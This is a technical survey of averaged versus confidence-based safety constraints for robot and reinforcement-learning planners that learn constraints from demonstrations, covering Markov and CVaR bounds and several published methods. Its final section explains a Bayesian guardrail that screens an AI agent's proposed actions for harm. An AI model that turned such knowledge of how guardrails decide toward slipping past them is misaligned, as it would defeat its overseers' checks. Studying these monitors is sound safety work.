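To get from an average to a confidence, replace every violation rate above ε by ε and every other rate by 0. This never increases v, so the mean of the replaced values, ε·P(v > ε | D), is at most E[v | D]. Dividing by ε gives Markov's inequality:

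P(v > ε | D) ≤ E[v | D]/ε.

If the averaged rate is at most εδ, the right-hand side is at most δ and the confidence constraint holds. At ε = δ = 0.05, this means an averaged rate of at most 0.0025, twenty times stricter than the averaged constraint at ε. No larger limit on the averaged rate would guarantee this in general. For example, a plan with a violation rate of 0.051 under hypotheses with total posterior probability 0.051, and a rate of 0 under the others, has an averaged rate of only 0.0026 but fails the confidence constraint. For the workbench robot, the Markov route is only moderately wasteful, requiring 89.7 cm when 82.9 cm would be enough.

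In the other direction, suppose that the confidence constraint holds. The average is highest if the plan breaks the rule at exactly the rate ε under the hypotheses that meet the threshold and on every run under the remaining ones, which hold at most δ of the posterior. Hence

E[v | D] ≤ (1 − δ)ε + δ.

When ε = δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.0975. The plan in the earlier example with rates of 0.05 and 1 reaches this limit exactly.

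Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derive this bound to test an argument they had seen in safety assessments. In that argument, an assessor who is 99% confident that a program fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands treats 1 in 1,000 as a certainly safe figure. By this bound, however, the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as 1 in 100, because the 1% of doubt might all lie on a program that always fails. For 1 in 1,000 to be safe, an assessor who claims 1 in 10,000 would need 99.91% confidence in the claim. Lowering the threshold can't make up for too much doubt, since the bound on the average failure probability is always larger than δ.

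Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests only on an expert's initial beliefs. It improves quickly once the system has a track record. With 99% prior confidence in a failure probability below 0.0005, the highest possible average falls from 0.0105 to 0.0006 after 50 demands without a failure, because a program that always fails could not have produced a single success. The workbench robot is also far from the worst case, since its averaged rate at 82.9 cm is 0.01, about a tenth of the limit.

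A planner can make the confidence constraint guarantee an averaged violation rate of at most 5% by lowering both ε and δ. With ε = δ = 0.025, the averaged rate is at most 4.94%.

The two bounds have different worst-case posteriors. For a given confidence, the average is highest when the violation rate is either ε or 1. For a given average, the confidence is lowest when the rate is either 0 or just above ε. Salako and Muhammad found that the worst-case prior also depends on the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that any error from using the wrong prior is towards unjustified optimism.

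### Neither requirement implies the other

With the same ε in both requirements, passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. Plan P passes the averaged constraint and fails the confidence constraint at ε = δ = 0.05, but it would pass both with a looser δ. For other plans, no reasonable δ would help. Suppose a plan has a violation rate of 0.051 under 98% of the posterior and 0 under the remaining 2%. Its averaged rate is 0.04998, so it passes the averaged constraint, though the posterior confidence that its rate is within 5% is only 2%. Few people would worry about the difference between 5% and 5.1%. Plan P is more worrying because when its violation rate exceeds the threshold, it does so by a factor of eight.

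For the opposite direction, take a plan with a violation rate of 0.02 under hypotheses with a total posterior probability of 0.96 and a rate of 1 under the rest. The posterior confidence that its rate is within 5% is 96%, so it passes the confidence constraint. Its averaged rate is

0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.0592,

so it fails the averaged constraint. It doesn't fail because it sits close to the threshold, since its usual rate is well under half of ε. The unlikely hypotheses contribute 0.04 to the average on their own, which leaves 0.01 for everything else, and the usual rate contributes nearly twice that.

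Violation rates of 1 can occur in practice. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, argue that beliefs about a complex system should leave some probability for a very high failure rate, since systems such as the early Space Shuttle and the control system of Altona railway station failed the first time they were used. A learned constraint can fail in a similar way. If no demonstration went near a forbidden area, the posterior may assign a low probability to that area being forbidden, and a plan that passes through it will break the constraint on every run.

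Ordinary beliefs can also lead the averaged constraint to accept a plan that the confidence constraint rejects, as with plan P. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) model an engineer's belief about a safety system's failure probability with a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The engineer considers a failure probability of 0.003 most likely, but is unsure enough that the mean is 0.01. The posterior confidence that the failure probability is below 0.01 is then about 67%. At ε = 0.01, the averaged constraint just holds, and the confidence constraint fails for any δ below a third.

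They also asked 12 experts from several European countries to judge a safety function based on a nuclear case study. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that its failure probability was below 0.01, yet the average failure probability implied by their beliefs was about 0.01. Under these beliefs, the system would narrowly pass an averaged constraint at ε = 0.01 but fail a confidence constraint with δ = 0.05. We can't tell from a dozen people and one system how common such skewed beliefs are, but the experiment makes them plausible.

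### A requirement that implies both

A cap on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the violation rate is stricter than both requirements. To compute it, sort the hypotheses by violation rate, take the worst ones until they hold exactly δ of the posterior (splitting the last one if necessary), and average v over that share. The requirement is

CVaR(v) ≤ ε.

Requiring the mean of v over the worst δ share of the posterior to be at most ε implies both constraints. Every rate in that share is at least as high as the (1 − δ)-quantile of v, so the quantile is also at most ε, which is the confidence constraint. The averaged constraint holds because the mean over the whole posterior can't be higher than the mean over the worst share.

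For the plan with rates of 0.02 and 1, the worst 5% of the posterior consists of the 4% with a rate of 1 and another 1% with a rate of 0.02. Its CVaR is

(0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.02)/0.05 = 0.804,

far above 0.05. The cap can also reject a plan that passes both of the other tests. A plan with a rate of 0.01 under 97% of the posterior and 0.5 under 3% has an averaged rate of 0.0247 and a posterior confidence of 97%, but its CVaR is 0.304. If the suspected hypothesis is true, the robot breaks the rule on every second run, and only the CVaR requirement objects.

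There is a close link between CVaR and Markov's inequality. Markov's argument compares v with zero, but it works equally well from any level t below ε. If (v − t)₊ stands for the amount by which v exceeds t, or 0 if it does not, then

P(v > ε | D) ≤ E[(v − t)₊ | D]/(ε − t).

The right-hand side is at most δ when t + E[(v − t)₊ | D]/δ ≤ ε. Minimizing the left side of this condition over t gives the CVaR. Setting t = 0 gives the Markov condition, E[v | D] ≤ εδ, so any plan that meets the Markov condition also meets the CVaR cap. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) describes the general version of this construction and notes that the function behind CVaR is the least conservative choice in a family of convex bounds.

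The table gives the clearances for the workbench robot with μ = 50 cm, σ = τ = 10 cm and ε = δ = 0.05.

| Requirement | Planned clearance | Averaged violation rate | Posterior confidence that v ≤ 5% | Mean rate over the worst 5% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged constraint | 73.3 cm | 5.0% | 75% | 40% |
| Confidence constraint | 82.9 cm | 1.0% | 95% | 12.5% |
| CVaR at most ε | about 88 cm | 0.3% | 99% | 5% |
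| Averaged rate at most εδ | 89.7 cm | 0.25% | 99% | about 4% |

The CVaR cap requires the robot to leave about 5 cm more room than the confidence constraint does, but it lowers the mean violation rate over the worst 5% of the posterior from 12.5% to 5%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much space the workshop has.

Optimisation researchers often use CVaR as a stand-in for a chance constraint. According to *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025), it is the tightest convex approximation that guarantees the original constraint, provided the constraint function is convex in the decision. Violation rates often aren't convex in the decision; the robot's rate, for example, is convex in m only where the planned clearance exceeds the required one. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) adds that the approximation is often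 overly conservative in practice and gives significantly worse objective values than an exact formulation. That criticism applies when the designer wanted the chance constraint itself, but a designer who cares about violation rates in the excluded δ has a reason to accept part of the loss in objective value.

The cap takes CVaR over the posterior, not over the randomness that remains for a fixed parameter. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) calls the risk measure over the posterior the outer one and the risk measure over that randomness the inner one. Lobo and colleagues point out that many reinforcement learning methods apply CVaR to the randomness of the system, not to uncertainty about the model.

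Suppose a designer pools the possible runs across all hypotheses, scores each run 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and takes the mean of the worst 5% of runs. If the averaged violation rate is at most 5%, those runs include every violation, so the mean is E[v | D]/0.05, which depends only on the averaged rate. It is 0.8 for both plan P and plan Q, whereas the CVaR over the posterior is 0.4 for P and 0.04 for Q.

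## Which of the two do methods that learn constraints from demonstrations enforce?

Most of these methods enforce neither requirement, because they learn one constraint from the demonstrations and then plan as if it were certain. Among the methods that keep a posterior, two robot planners cap the posterior probability of a violation, in a setting where the averaged and confidence constraints are the same. Bayesian methods from reinforcement learning average the possible constraints into one, which comes close to the averaged constraint. A method from 2024 uses a quantile instead of the average, which comes close to the confidence constraint but doesn't quite enforce it.

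### Planning inside a set of possible constraints

Chou and colleagues treat a demonstration as the solution of an optimisation problem, in which the demonstrator minimises an objective such as distance while respecting a constraint the learner cannot see. A path that no small allowed change would improve satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard set of equations and inequalities for constrained optima. For a path around an obstacle, these conditions imply that a constraint blocked the demonstrator wherever cutting a corner would have shortened the path.

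The learner looks for the set F of all θ under which the demonstrations satisfy these conditions. If the forbidden region is a union of axis-aligned boxes, F is also a union of boxes, in parameter space. The algorithm finds the largest box that fits inside F, removes it and searches again until nothing remains. Chou and colleagues prove that for such forbidden regions the search ends after finitely many rounds and the resulting boxes cover all of F. The posterior is the prior restricted to F and rescaled.

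A plan must then satisfy

P(π is safe | D) = ∫ p(θ | D) dθ ≥ 1 − ε,

where the integral runs over the hypotheses that the plan respects. This set can have almost any shape, which makes the integral hard to compute while the plan is still changing. The planner therefore chooses the path together with a few non-overlapping boxes B₁, …, Bₙ inside F. The path has to respect every hypothesis in every box, and the boxes have to be large enough:

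Σ vol(Bᵢ) ≥ (1 − ε) vol(F).

With a uniform prior, the boxes' share of the volume equals their posterior probability, so they form a credible set. The result is conservative because the path may also be safe under hypotheses outside the boxes. However, the planner can miss a path with a better objective value if the hypotheses under which that path is safe don't fit neatly into boxes.

The robot's motion is known and deterministic here, so the two requirements coincide and the ε in the formula serves as both ε and δ. With random motion, a designer would have to choose between them. Requiring v ≤ ε for every hypothesis in the boxes would give the confidence constraint, while weighting each hypothesis in the integral by 1 − v would give the averaged one.

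The main experiment simulates a four-rotor drone that carries a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size. A single demonstration leaves seven parameters to infer, six for the obstacle and one for the limit on control effort. The new flight may last only 30 time steps, and no path that short respects every hypothesis, so the planner minimizes ε. Its first plan climbs over every possible obstacle but risks exceeding the control limit, and it respects 69.1% of the hypotheses. If the drone's sensors detect a violation, the planner updates the posterior and switches to another plan.

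Chou and colleagues compared this policy with two baselines. The sampling baseline draws possible constraints one at a time, planning a path that avoids all those drawn so far, and when no such path exists, it uses the last one it found. The optimistic baseline avoids only what is certainly forbidden. Before reaching the goal, the drone averaged 0.54 violations with the new policy, 1.30 with the sampling baseline and 9.10 with the optimistic one.

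The planner's probabilities were also accurate in simulation. The first plan and the four contingency plans have posterior probabilities of being safe of 69.1%, 54.9%, 56.3%, 73.9% and 98.0%, with each contingency plan's probability computed after the previous plan has failed. These imply an average of about 0.52 violations, close to the 0.54 observed, and over 500,000 simulated trials the whole distribution of violations closely matched the prediction. But the simulation drew the true constraints from the planner's own posterior, so it confirms that the integration over boxes is accurate, not that the posterior would be right about a real demonstrator, who might keep further from an obstacle than necessary. It also doesn't test a strict threshold, because the first plan has a 31% chance of a violation, which is too high for any ordinary threshold.

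In another experiment, a drone flew through a maze with five partly known obstacles. A path that was safe under every hypothesis about the obstacles required a control effort of 6.29. The new policy, with extra constraints that let the drone brake before any collision, averaged 1.28. An optimistic planner averaged 5.51 because it kept exploring a likely dead end.

The posterior covers only the family of constraints that the designer chose. In a third experiment, a robot arm near a storage rack bumped into an unmodelled box. No single box-shaped region was consistent with both the demonstrations and the bump, so the algorithm added a second box to its model and planned again. It could correct the model because the contradiction was obvious. A subtler mismatch would leave F non-empty, and 1 − ε would then refer to the wrong set of constraints.

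### The Gaussian-process version

Boxes represent shelves and walls better than they represent trees, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of boxes. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) replaces the boxes with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which a function's values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Here the function g(x) is at most 0 where the constraint permits the state x and positive where it forbids it. The method uses the KKT conditions to find some of the points where the demonstrator was up against the boundary, so that g = 0, and the direction the boundary faces at each. It then trains the Gaussian process on these points and directions.

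For a path through the states x₁, …, x_K, the planner requires

P(g(x₁) ≤ 0, …, g(x_K) ≤ 0 | D) ≥ 1 − δ.

It grows a tree of paths from the starting point and adds a new state only if the whole path back to the start still meets this bound. Checking each state separately would not be enough, because the probability that the path is safe also depends on how the states are related. If each of 30 states is safe with probability 0.99, the path is safe with probability 0.74 when the states are independent and 0.99 when they are all safe or all unsafe together. The joint normal distribution accounts for this dependence. The motion is again deterministic, so this bound is also both a Bayes-averaged and a confidence-over-probability constraint.

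At a required probability of 0.9, the method produced five plans for a simulated car and six for a drone flying around a tree-shaped obstacle, and all eleven respected the true constraint. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because eleven independent plans that each had exactly a 90% chance of respecting the constraint would all do so about 31% of the time.

The same experiments give the clearest measurement of how a mean constraint differs from a quantile constraint. Suppose a planner marks a state as safe when

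μ(x) + kσ(x) ≤ 0,

where μ and σ are the posterior mean and standard deviation of g at that state. With k = 0 this is the mean constraint, which for a normal distribution accepts any state that is more likely safe than not. With k = 2.33 it is a quantile constraint that accepts only states with at least a 99% posterior probability of being safe. The table gives the percentage of states that each rule wrongly marks as safe or as unsafe.

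| Task | Wrongly safe, mean | Wrongly safe, 99% | Wrongly unsafe, mean | Wrongly unsafe, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a cup | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.02 | 4.7 |
| Car on hilly ground | 1.74 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 66.3 |
| Drone, two boxes | 3.23 | 0.14 | 1.65 | 87.2 |
| Drone, tree | 0.59 | 0.000 | 0.73 | 37.8 |
| Three-link arm | 1.40 | 0.003 | 0.66 | 73.5 |

For the car, the quantile rule cuts the dangerous errors by a factor of about 40, but it also closes two thirds of the map unnecessarily. A milder rule doesn't help much. At k = 1 (84% confidence), it still closes 59% of the car's map and 81% of the space around the two boxes, because the Gaussian process's uncertainty is high everywhere far from the demonstrations. Chou and colleagues consider this caution potentially useful because it keeps plans near the data, but it is less useful to a robot whose goal is far from the data.

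The family of constraints also makes a large difference for the tree. An earlier method that fits a union of up to six boxes wrongly marked 14.9% of states as safe, compared with 0.59% for the mean of the Gaussian process.

### Averaging the constraint

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint by alternating between two steps. It trains a policy under the current estimate of the constraint, then changes the estimate where the policy's behaviour departs from the demonstrations. The Bayesian version, by Papadimitriou and colleagues, divides the world into discrete states, and a constraint hypothesis lists which of them are forbidden. The algorithm draws samples of such lists from the posterior. Liu and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the samples to one constraint C:

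C_MAP = the C with the highest p(C | D), and C_mean = E[C | D].

Scobee and Sastry search for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely, which is also the most probable constraint if the prior is uniform. Planning with only the most probable constraint discards what is known about the other candidates. In the room with three keep-out zones and the lower prior for the larger zone, zone A is the most probable, at 49%. It closes only the straight route, so a planner that keeps only zone A treats the south route as safe, even though zones B and C both close that route and together hold 51% of the posterior.

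The mean keeps more. For each state it records the posterior probability that the state is forbidden, which is 0.51 for the south route and 0.82 for the straight one. If the planner uses these numbers as costs, it comes close to enforcing the averaged constraint. Let c(x, θ) be 1 if hypothesis θ forbids state x and 0 otherwise, and let c̄(x) be its posterior mean. The motion under a fixed plan doesn't depend on θ, so the order of the sums can change:

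Σ p(θ | D) E_π[Σ c(x_t, θ)] = E_π[Σ c̄(x_t)].

The left side is the expected number of forbidden steps, averaged over the posterior, and the right side uses only the mean constraint. The probability of at least one forbidden step can't exceed the expected number of such steps, so capping the right side at ε guarantees an averaged violation rate of at most ε. This cap is stricter than necessary because a run that spends ten steps in a forbidden zone counts ten times. An algorithm that discounts later steps can underestimate the number of forbidden steps and lose the guarantee.

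Two shortcuts with similar names don't have this property. One averages the parameter instead of the cost, as when the workbench robot plans for the mean required clearance. The other rounds the mean map, for example by forbidding only states with a posterior probability above one half. That rule would allow a path through 20 states that each have a 4% chance of being forbidden. If at most one of the 20 can be forbidden, the path breaks the constraint with probability 0.8.

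Papadimitriou and Brown avoid training a new policy for every candidate constraint and also infer how severe each violation is. With graded severities, a limit on expected cost no longer corresponds to a limit on the probability of a violation, so a designer who wants either chance constraint has to define which severities count as a violation.

The full posterior is intractable when states and actions are continuous. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a variational method, which fits a simpler distribution as closely as possible to the true posterior. For each state x and action a, a neural network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution over φ(x, a), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the constraint permits the action. The cost is 1 − φ(x, a). The paper compares this method with several that produce only a single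 estimate, such as a classifier trained to tell expert behaviour from the learner's own.

Accounts differ on how the policy then uses the distribution. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) says that such methods return the mean constraint, while Liu and colleagues say that they typically sample constraints from the distribution. This difference has little effect on the requirement, because fresh samples average out to the mean when the limit is on expected cost. Either way, the policy faces something like the constraint averaged over an approximate posterior.

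The variational method can't supply the confidence constraint because it fits a separate distribution for each state and action, and these don't record which states are forbidden together. Suppose a plan crosses two zones, each with a 5% chance of being forbidden. If one hypothesis forbids both zones and the others forbid neither, the plan is safe with 95% confidence. If two different hypotheses forbid one zone each, the confidence is 90%. The average number of forbidden zones crossed is 0.1 in both cases.

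The mean also doesn't reflect how much evidence it is based on, which is the main complaint of Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues. They want a constraint that, at a fixed confidence level, starts strict when demonstrations are few and loosens as more arrive.

### A quantile in place of the mean

Their method defines φ(τ) as the share of people who would judge a trajectory τ to be safe, for instance a particular lane change on a motorway. The learner doesn't know this share and describes it with a Beta distribution. The user chooses a confidence level λ, and the method replaces φ(τ) with its (1 − λ)-quantile φ\*(τ), so that

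P(φ(τ) ≥ φ\*(τ)) = λ.

Suppose the distribution for one trajectory is Beta(8, 2) and for another Beta(80, 20). Both have a mean of 0.8, so a mean constraint treats the trajectories alike. At 90% confidence, φ\* is 0.63 for the first and 0.75 for the second, which has ten times as much evidence. But a quantile constraint is more cautious than a mean constraint only when λ is high enough. At 30% confidence, φ\* for the first trajectory is 0.88, which is above the mean.

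The direction of the quantile also matters and is easy to get wrong. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues use the example of a minimum gap d between cars, and require the true safe gap to be at least d with 90% confidence. A car that kept exactly that gap would probably be too close. A cautious driver wants the true safe gap to be at most d with 90% confidence.

The policy is then trained to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected value of 1 − φ\*(τ) below a threshold. (The printed algorithm caps φ\* itself, apparently a slip, since φ\* is high for safe trajectories.)

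The experiments cover seven domains, each with 50 repeats. Five simulate bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with random noise added to every step. Most of these bodies must not move too far in one direction, although that direction is easier or earns more reward. The other two domains use recorded motorway traffic; one requires at least 20 metres between cars, and the other limits speed to 40 metres per second. At a confidence level of 70%, the method had lower violation rates and higher rewards than four earlier methods, and most of the differences were statistically significant. The exceptions were in the Biased Pendulum task, where every method did badly.

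For a simulated two-legged walker with 150 demonstrations, the researchers set the confidence level to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Higher confidence gave fewer violations and less reward. When they fixed the level at 80% and used 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. A user would want a confidence setting to behave this way, but it is harder to determine whether the setting is a posterior probability and whether the experiments confirm its value.

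**Is the Beta distribution a posterior?** In a Bayesian calculation, the data determine one distribution, and the user can then read off its quantile at any level. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues instead choose the weights w of a neural network to maximise

∏ exp(βr(τ)) φ\*(τ) / Z(w),

where the product runs over the demonstrations, r is the reward and Z(w) normalises the result. This is maximum likelihood, with the quantile standing in for the feasibility of a trajectory. The confidence level enters only through φ\*. A network that could output any Beta distribution could therefore reach the same φ\* at every level, simply by shifting or narrowing the distribution when λ is high, and the setting would have no effect.

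The structure of the network limits this. It compares a trajectory with each demonstration and turns each comparison into counts between 0 and 1 for "safe" and "unsafe". If the counts simply add up to the Beta parameters, as the description suggests, 150 demonstrations allow at most a Beta(151, 1) distribution, so φ\* can be at most 0.985 at 90% confidence and 0.998 at 30%. λ therefore constrains the fit, and the walker experiment shows that it has an effect in practice. But the size of the effect depends on the architecture and the training, and nothing in the procedure ensures that 90% confidence corresponds to a posterior probability of 90%.

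The researchers checked calibration on 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories per task. Their method's probabilities of feasibility matched the correct labels better than the variational method's in four of the five MuJoCo tasks, and about as well in the Biased Pendulum. This is useful evidence about the probabilities for individual trajectories, but it doesn't establish that the learned constraint is strict enough in a share λ of cases.

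The researchers aim to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability λ. They point out that at λ = 70% the violation rate falls below 30% in every MuJoCo task except the Biased Pendulum, and that at λ = 80% it falls below 20% for the walker. This comparison treats δ as if it were ε. The 30% is the probability that the learned constraint is too loose, whereas the violation rate measures how often runs break the true constraint, so a rate below 30% does not confirm 70% confidence.

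Suppose all 50 repeats learned a constraint that was slightly too loose, and each resulting policy broke the true constraint on 25% of its runs. The violation rate would be 25%, so the check would succeed even though none of the learned constraints was strict enough. The comparison makes some sense if each policy either always or never breaks the constraint, because a failure rate of 30% among the repeats would then produce an average violation rate of 30%. But the MuJoCo tasks have noise at every step, so intermediate rates are possible. Even without noise, the claim would imply an average below 30% for the policies, but observing that average would not prove the claim about the constraints.

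A direct test would be to count how many of the 50 repeats learned a constraint at least as strict as the true one. At 70% confidence, about 35 should. Each repeat would need its own new set of demonstrations, because changing only the random seed measures the randomness in training, not the uncertainty left by the data.

This method also differs from the confidence constraint in a way that would remain even with an exact posterior. It takes the quantile for each trajectory and then averages over trajectories, whereas the confidence constraint averages first, to get v(π, θ), and then takes the quantile over the hypotheses. Suppose a plan goes left on half its runs and right on the rest. The posterior probability is 20% that only the left route is forbidden, 20% that only the right one is, and 60% that both are fine. Each route is safe with probability 80%, so at λ = 70% the quantile cost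 of each is zero and the plan passes. But its violation rate is 0.5 with posterior probability 40%, so the confidence that it stays within any threshold below one half is 60%, which is below λ.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues describe their quantile method as the only one that learns a constraint with a stated confidence, and in their comparison they mark the box-based method of Chou and colleagues as lacking that confidence. This is fair if the output has to be a constraint that a policy can be trained on, but misleading about plans, because the box-based planner returns a plan that respects a set of hypotheses with a stated posterior probability. The planner needs known, deterministic motion to do so, while the quantile method learns in noisy simulators with up to 113 observed variables. However, the quantile method compares every trajectory with every demonstration, and its MuJoCo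 experiments took about 80 hours on average. The researchers also list as a limitation that it can't guarantee a policy free of violations.

### What newer methods do

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concentrates on learning a better constraint, and says less about how to plan when doubt remains.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* comes closest to the earlier planners, since it builds on the Gaussian-process version. For each candidate constraint that it draws from the posterior, it finds the boundary point where the posterior is most uncertain, and asks for a demonstration whose start and goal should make the path press against the boundary there. The start and goal must be safe under the candidate constraint, and each must also satisfy

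P(g(x) ≤ 0 | D) = Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x)) ≥ β.

(The published formula lacks the minus sign.) In the experiments, β is 0.55 or 0.3. It only helps to choose the next question for a demonstrator who knows the constraint, though a 30% probability would be unacceptable as a safety standard. The formula applies to single states, and the method doesn't use it to approve plans.

The learned constraint was more accurate when the method chose which demonstrations to ask for than when it asked at random. With a simulated vehicle and three obstacle shapes, it classified 99.6% to 100% of test points correctly, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for random requests. With a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 99.2% and 94.2%. Most of the mistakes with random requests were near the boundaries of the obstacles, where efficient plans tend to go.

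*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) keeps the uncertainty about the constraint but averages over it. The method trains Q-values, which estimate the long-run return from taking an action in a state. It raises them for the expert's actions and keeps them lower in states the expert never visited. It does this in expectation over the policy, the environment's randomness and the uncertainty about which states are safe, so it pools execution randomness with uncertainty about the constraint, as the averaged constraint does. The Q-values influence which actions the agent chooses, but the method sets no limit ε on the violation rate.

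Others return to a single constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) chooses the classifier c that best separates the states visited by a learned policy π̂ from those visited by the expert policy π_E:

ĉ = the c that maximises J(π̂, c) − J(π_E, c),

where J is the total cost that a policy incurs under c. The planner gets ĉ without any measure of how well a different classifier would have done.

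Zhang and colleagues also learn one constraint, and their contribution is learning it without unsafe data. Their method first learns a model of the system's motion from the demonstrations. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions, simulates the results and keeps the variations that earn more reward than the expert did. If the expert was optimal among safe behaviours, any variation that earns more must break the constraint somewhere. The method uses these simulated runs as examples of unsafe behaviour, so nobody has to perform them. The argument holds exactly only if the expert and the model are perfect, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a guide rather than a guarantee.

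In five simulated control tasks, their method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also trains on possibly unsafe runs. In one task, a four-legged robot went from 82 forbidden steps out of 1,000 to 15, with a slightly higher return. The researchers acknowledge that methods that track uncertainty aim to reduce the risk of violations, but object that these methods need trial runs in the environment. Their plans for future work cover uncertainty about rewards and motion, but not about the constraint.

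Their results show that a planner given a single estimate of a constraint cannot determine whether the estimate is too strict or too loose. In a simpler version of the four-legged task, the true constraint is that the robot's position must stay above −3.0. The new method estimated this limit as −2.05, and ICSDICE estimated it as −3.99. Both are wrong by about one unit, but the first error only makes the robot too cautious, while the second lets it enter positions that the true constraint forbids.

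The same paper includes a rare comparison between a learned constraint and the true one. In four simulated mazes, a planner plotted a route on a map and a simple controller followed it. With the true map, the robot spent 1.8%, 3.2%, 0% and 6.0% of its time in forbidden areas, because the controller sometimes clipped corners. With the learned maps, the figures were 4.2%, 8.5%, 8.0% and 9.3%. The violations in the third maze therefore came entirely from mistakes in the learned map, while about two thirds of the rate in the fourth would have occurred with a perfect map. This split is rough, since the two maps lead to different routes. The results also varied between training runs. In the first two mazes, the standard deviation of the violation rate with learned maps (6.8 and 12.1 percentage points) was larger than the mean. Some learned maps were therefore much worse than the average suggests,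 and a robot with only one map has no way to detect whether it is one of these.

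## What happened when an averaged and a cautious test screened the same agent's actions?

The Gaussian-process experiments applied a mean rule and a quantile rule to finished maps. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025, first released in 2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ran an averaged test and a more cautious one on a simulated agent that was still learning which actions were dangerous. Depending on its setting, the cautious test blocked almost every action, performed about as well as the averaged test, or often let the agent come to harm.

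They study a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. Each hypothesis is a theory about how the world works and assigns every action a probability of harm. This probability corresponds to the violation rate v(π, θ), and C corresponds to ε.

### A committee with one dissenter

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' harm probabilities amounts to giving each an equal vote, which works well as long as the majority agrees with the member who is right.

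Suppose there are ten members. Nine put the probability of harm from some action at 1%, and the tenth puts it at 90%. The average is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099,

so a guardrail with C = 0.1 allows the action. If the tenth member is right, the action will probably cause harm. A guardrail that used the highest estimate on the committee would block it, and because the member who is right sits on the committee, the highest estimate can never be below the true probability.

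The drawback of the cautious test is that one overly pessimistic theory can block every action. Theories also differ in how well they fit the data, and there may be infinitely many of them, some of which will predict disaster from any action. The test therefore needs a rule for which theories are plausible enough to count.

### The cautious test, step by step

The test ranks the theories by posterior probability, from highest to lowest. It then goes down the list, adding up the posterior probabilities, and keeps each theory whose posterior probability is at least α times the total so far, including its own. It estimates harm as the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps, and the guardrail blocks the action if this estimate exceeds C.

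Here is a made-up example with four theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Share of running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

At α = 0.01 the cautious test keeps all four theories and estimates the harm at 0.90. At α = 0.1 it keeps the first three, and the estimate falls to 0.30. At α = 0.3 it keeps only the first two, and the estimate is 0.02, below the posterior average of 0.101. So the cautious test is more permissive than the averaged one when α is large. At α = 1 it keeps only the top-ranked theory, which amounts to acting on the single best guess, as most constraint-learning methods do.

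Once a theory fails, every theory below it fails too, because the probabilities get smaller as the running total grows. The test also never keeps more than 1/α theories, because if it keeps k of them, the last one has at most 1/k of the running total, and that share must be at least α.

When members have equal posterior probability, the order in which the program lists them can decide whether the guardrail blocks an action, even though the evidence is the same. All ten members of the committee are tied, so the nth member on the list has exactly 1/n of the running total. At α = 0.1 all ten stay, and the estimate is 0.9. At α = 0.2 only the first five stay. If the dissenter is among them, the estimate is 0.9 and the guardrail blocks the action. Otherwise, the estimate is 0.01 and the action goes ahead.

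### What the bound guarantees

The main theoretical result, Proposition 4.5, concerns how small α must be for the test to keep the true theory. Let P(τ\*) be the prior probability of the true theory τ\*. If

α < δ · P(τ\*),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, at every step and for every action.

The proof follows the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability. Let p\* be that posterior now, and pⱼ the posterior of theory j. By Bayes' rule, after an observation z the reciprocal becomes

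Σ pⱼ Pⱼ(z) / (p\* P\*(z)),

where Pⱼ(z) and P\*(z) are the probabilities of z under theory j and under the true theory. To find the expected value of this expression, multiply it by P\*(z), since the true theory generates the data, and sum over z. P\*(z) cancels, the remaining probabilities sum to at most 1, and the result is at most 1/p\*. So the reciprocal never rises on average.

By Ville's inequality, if a non-negative quantity doesn't rise on average, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Applying this to the inverse of the true theory's posterior with k = 1/δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior always stays above δ times its prior. If α is smaller than δ times the prior, the true theory then always has at least a share α of the running total, because the total can't exceed 1. The test therefore keeps the true theory, and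 the maximum harm probability over the kept theories is at least the true harm probability.

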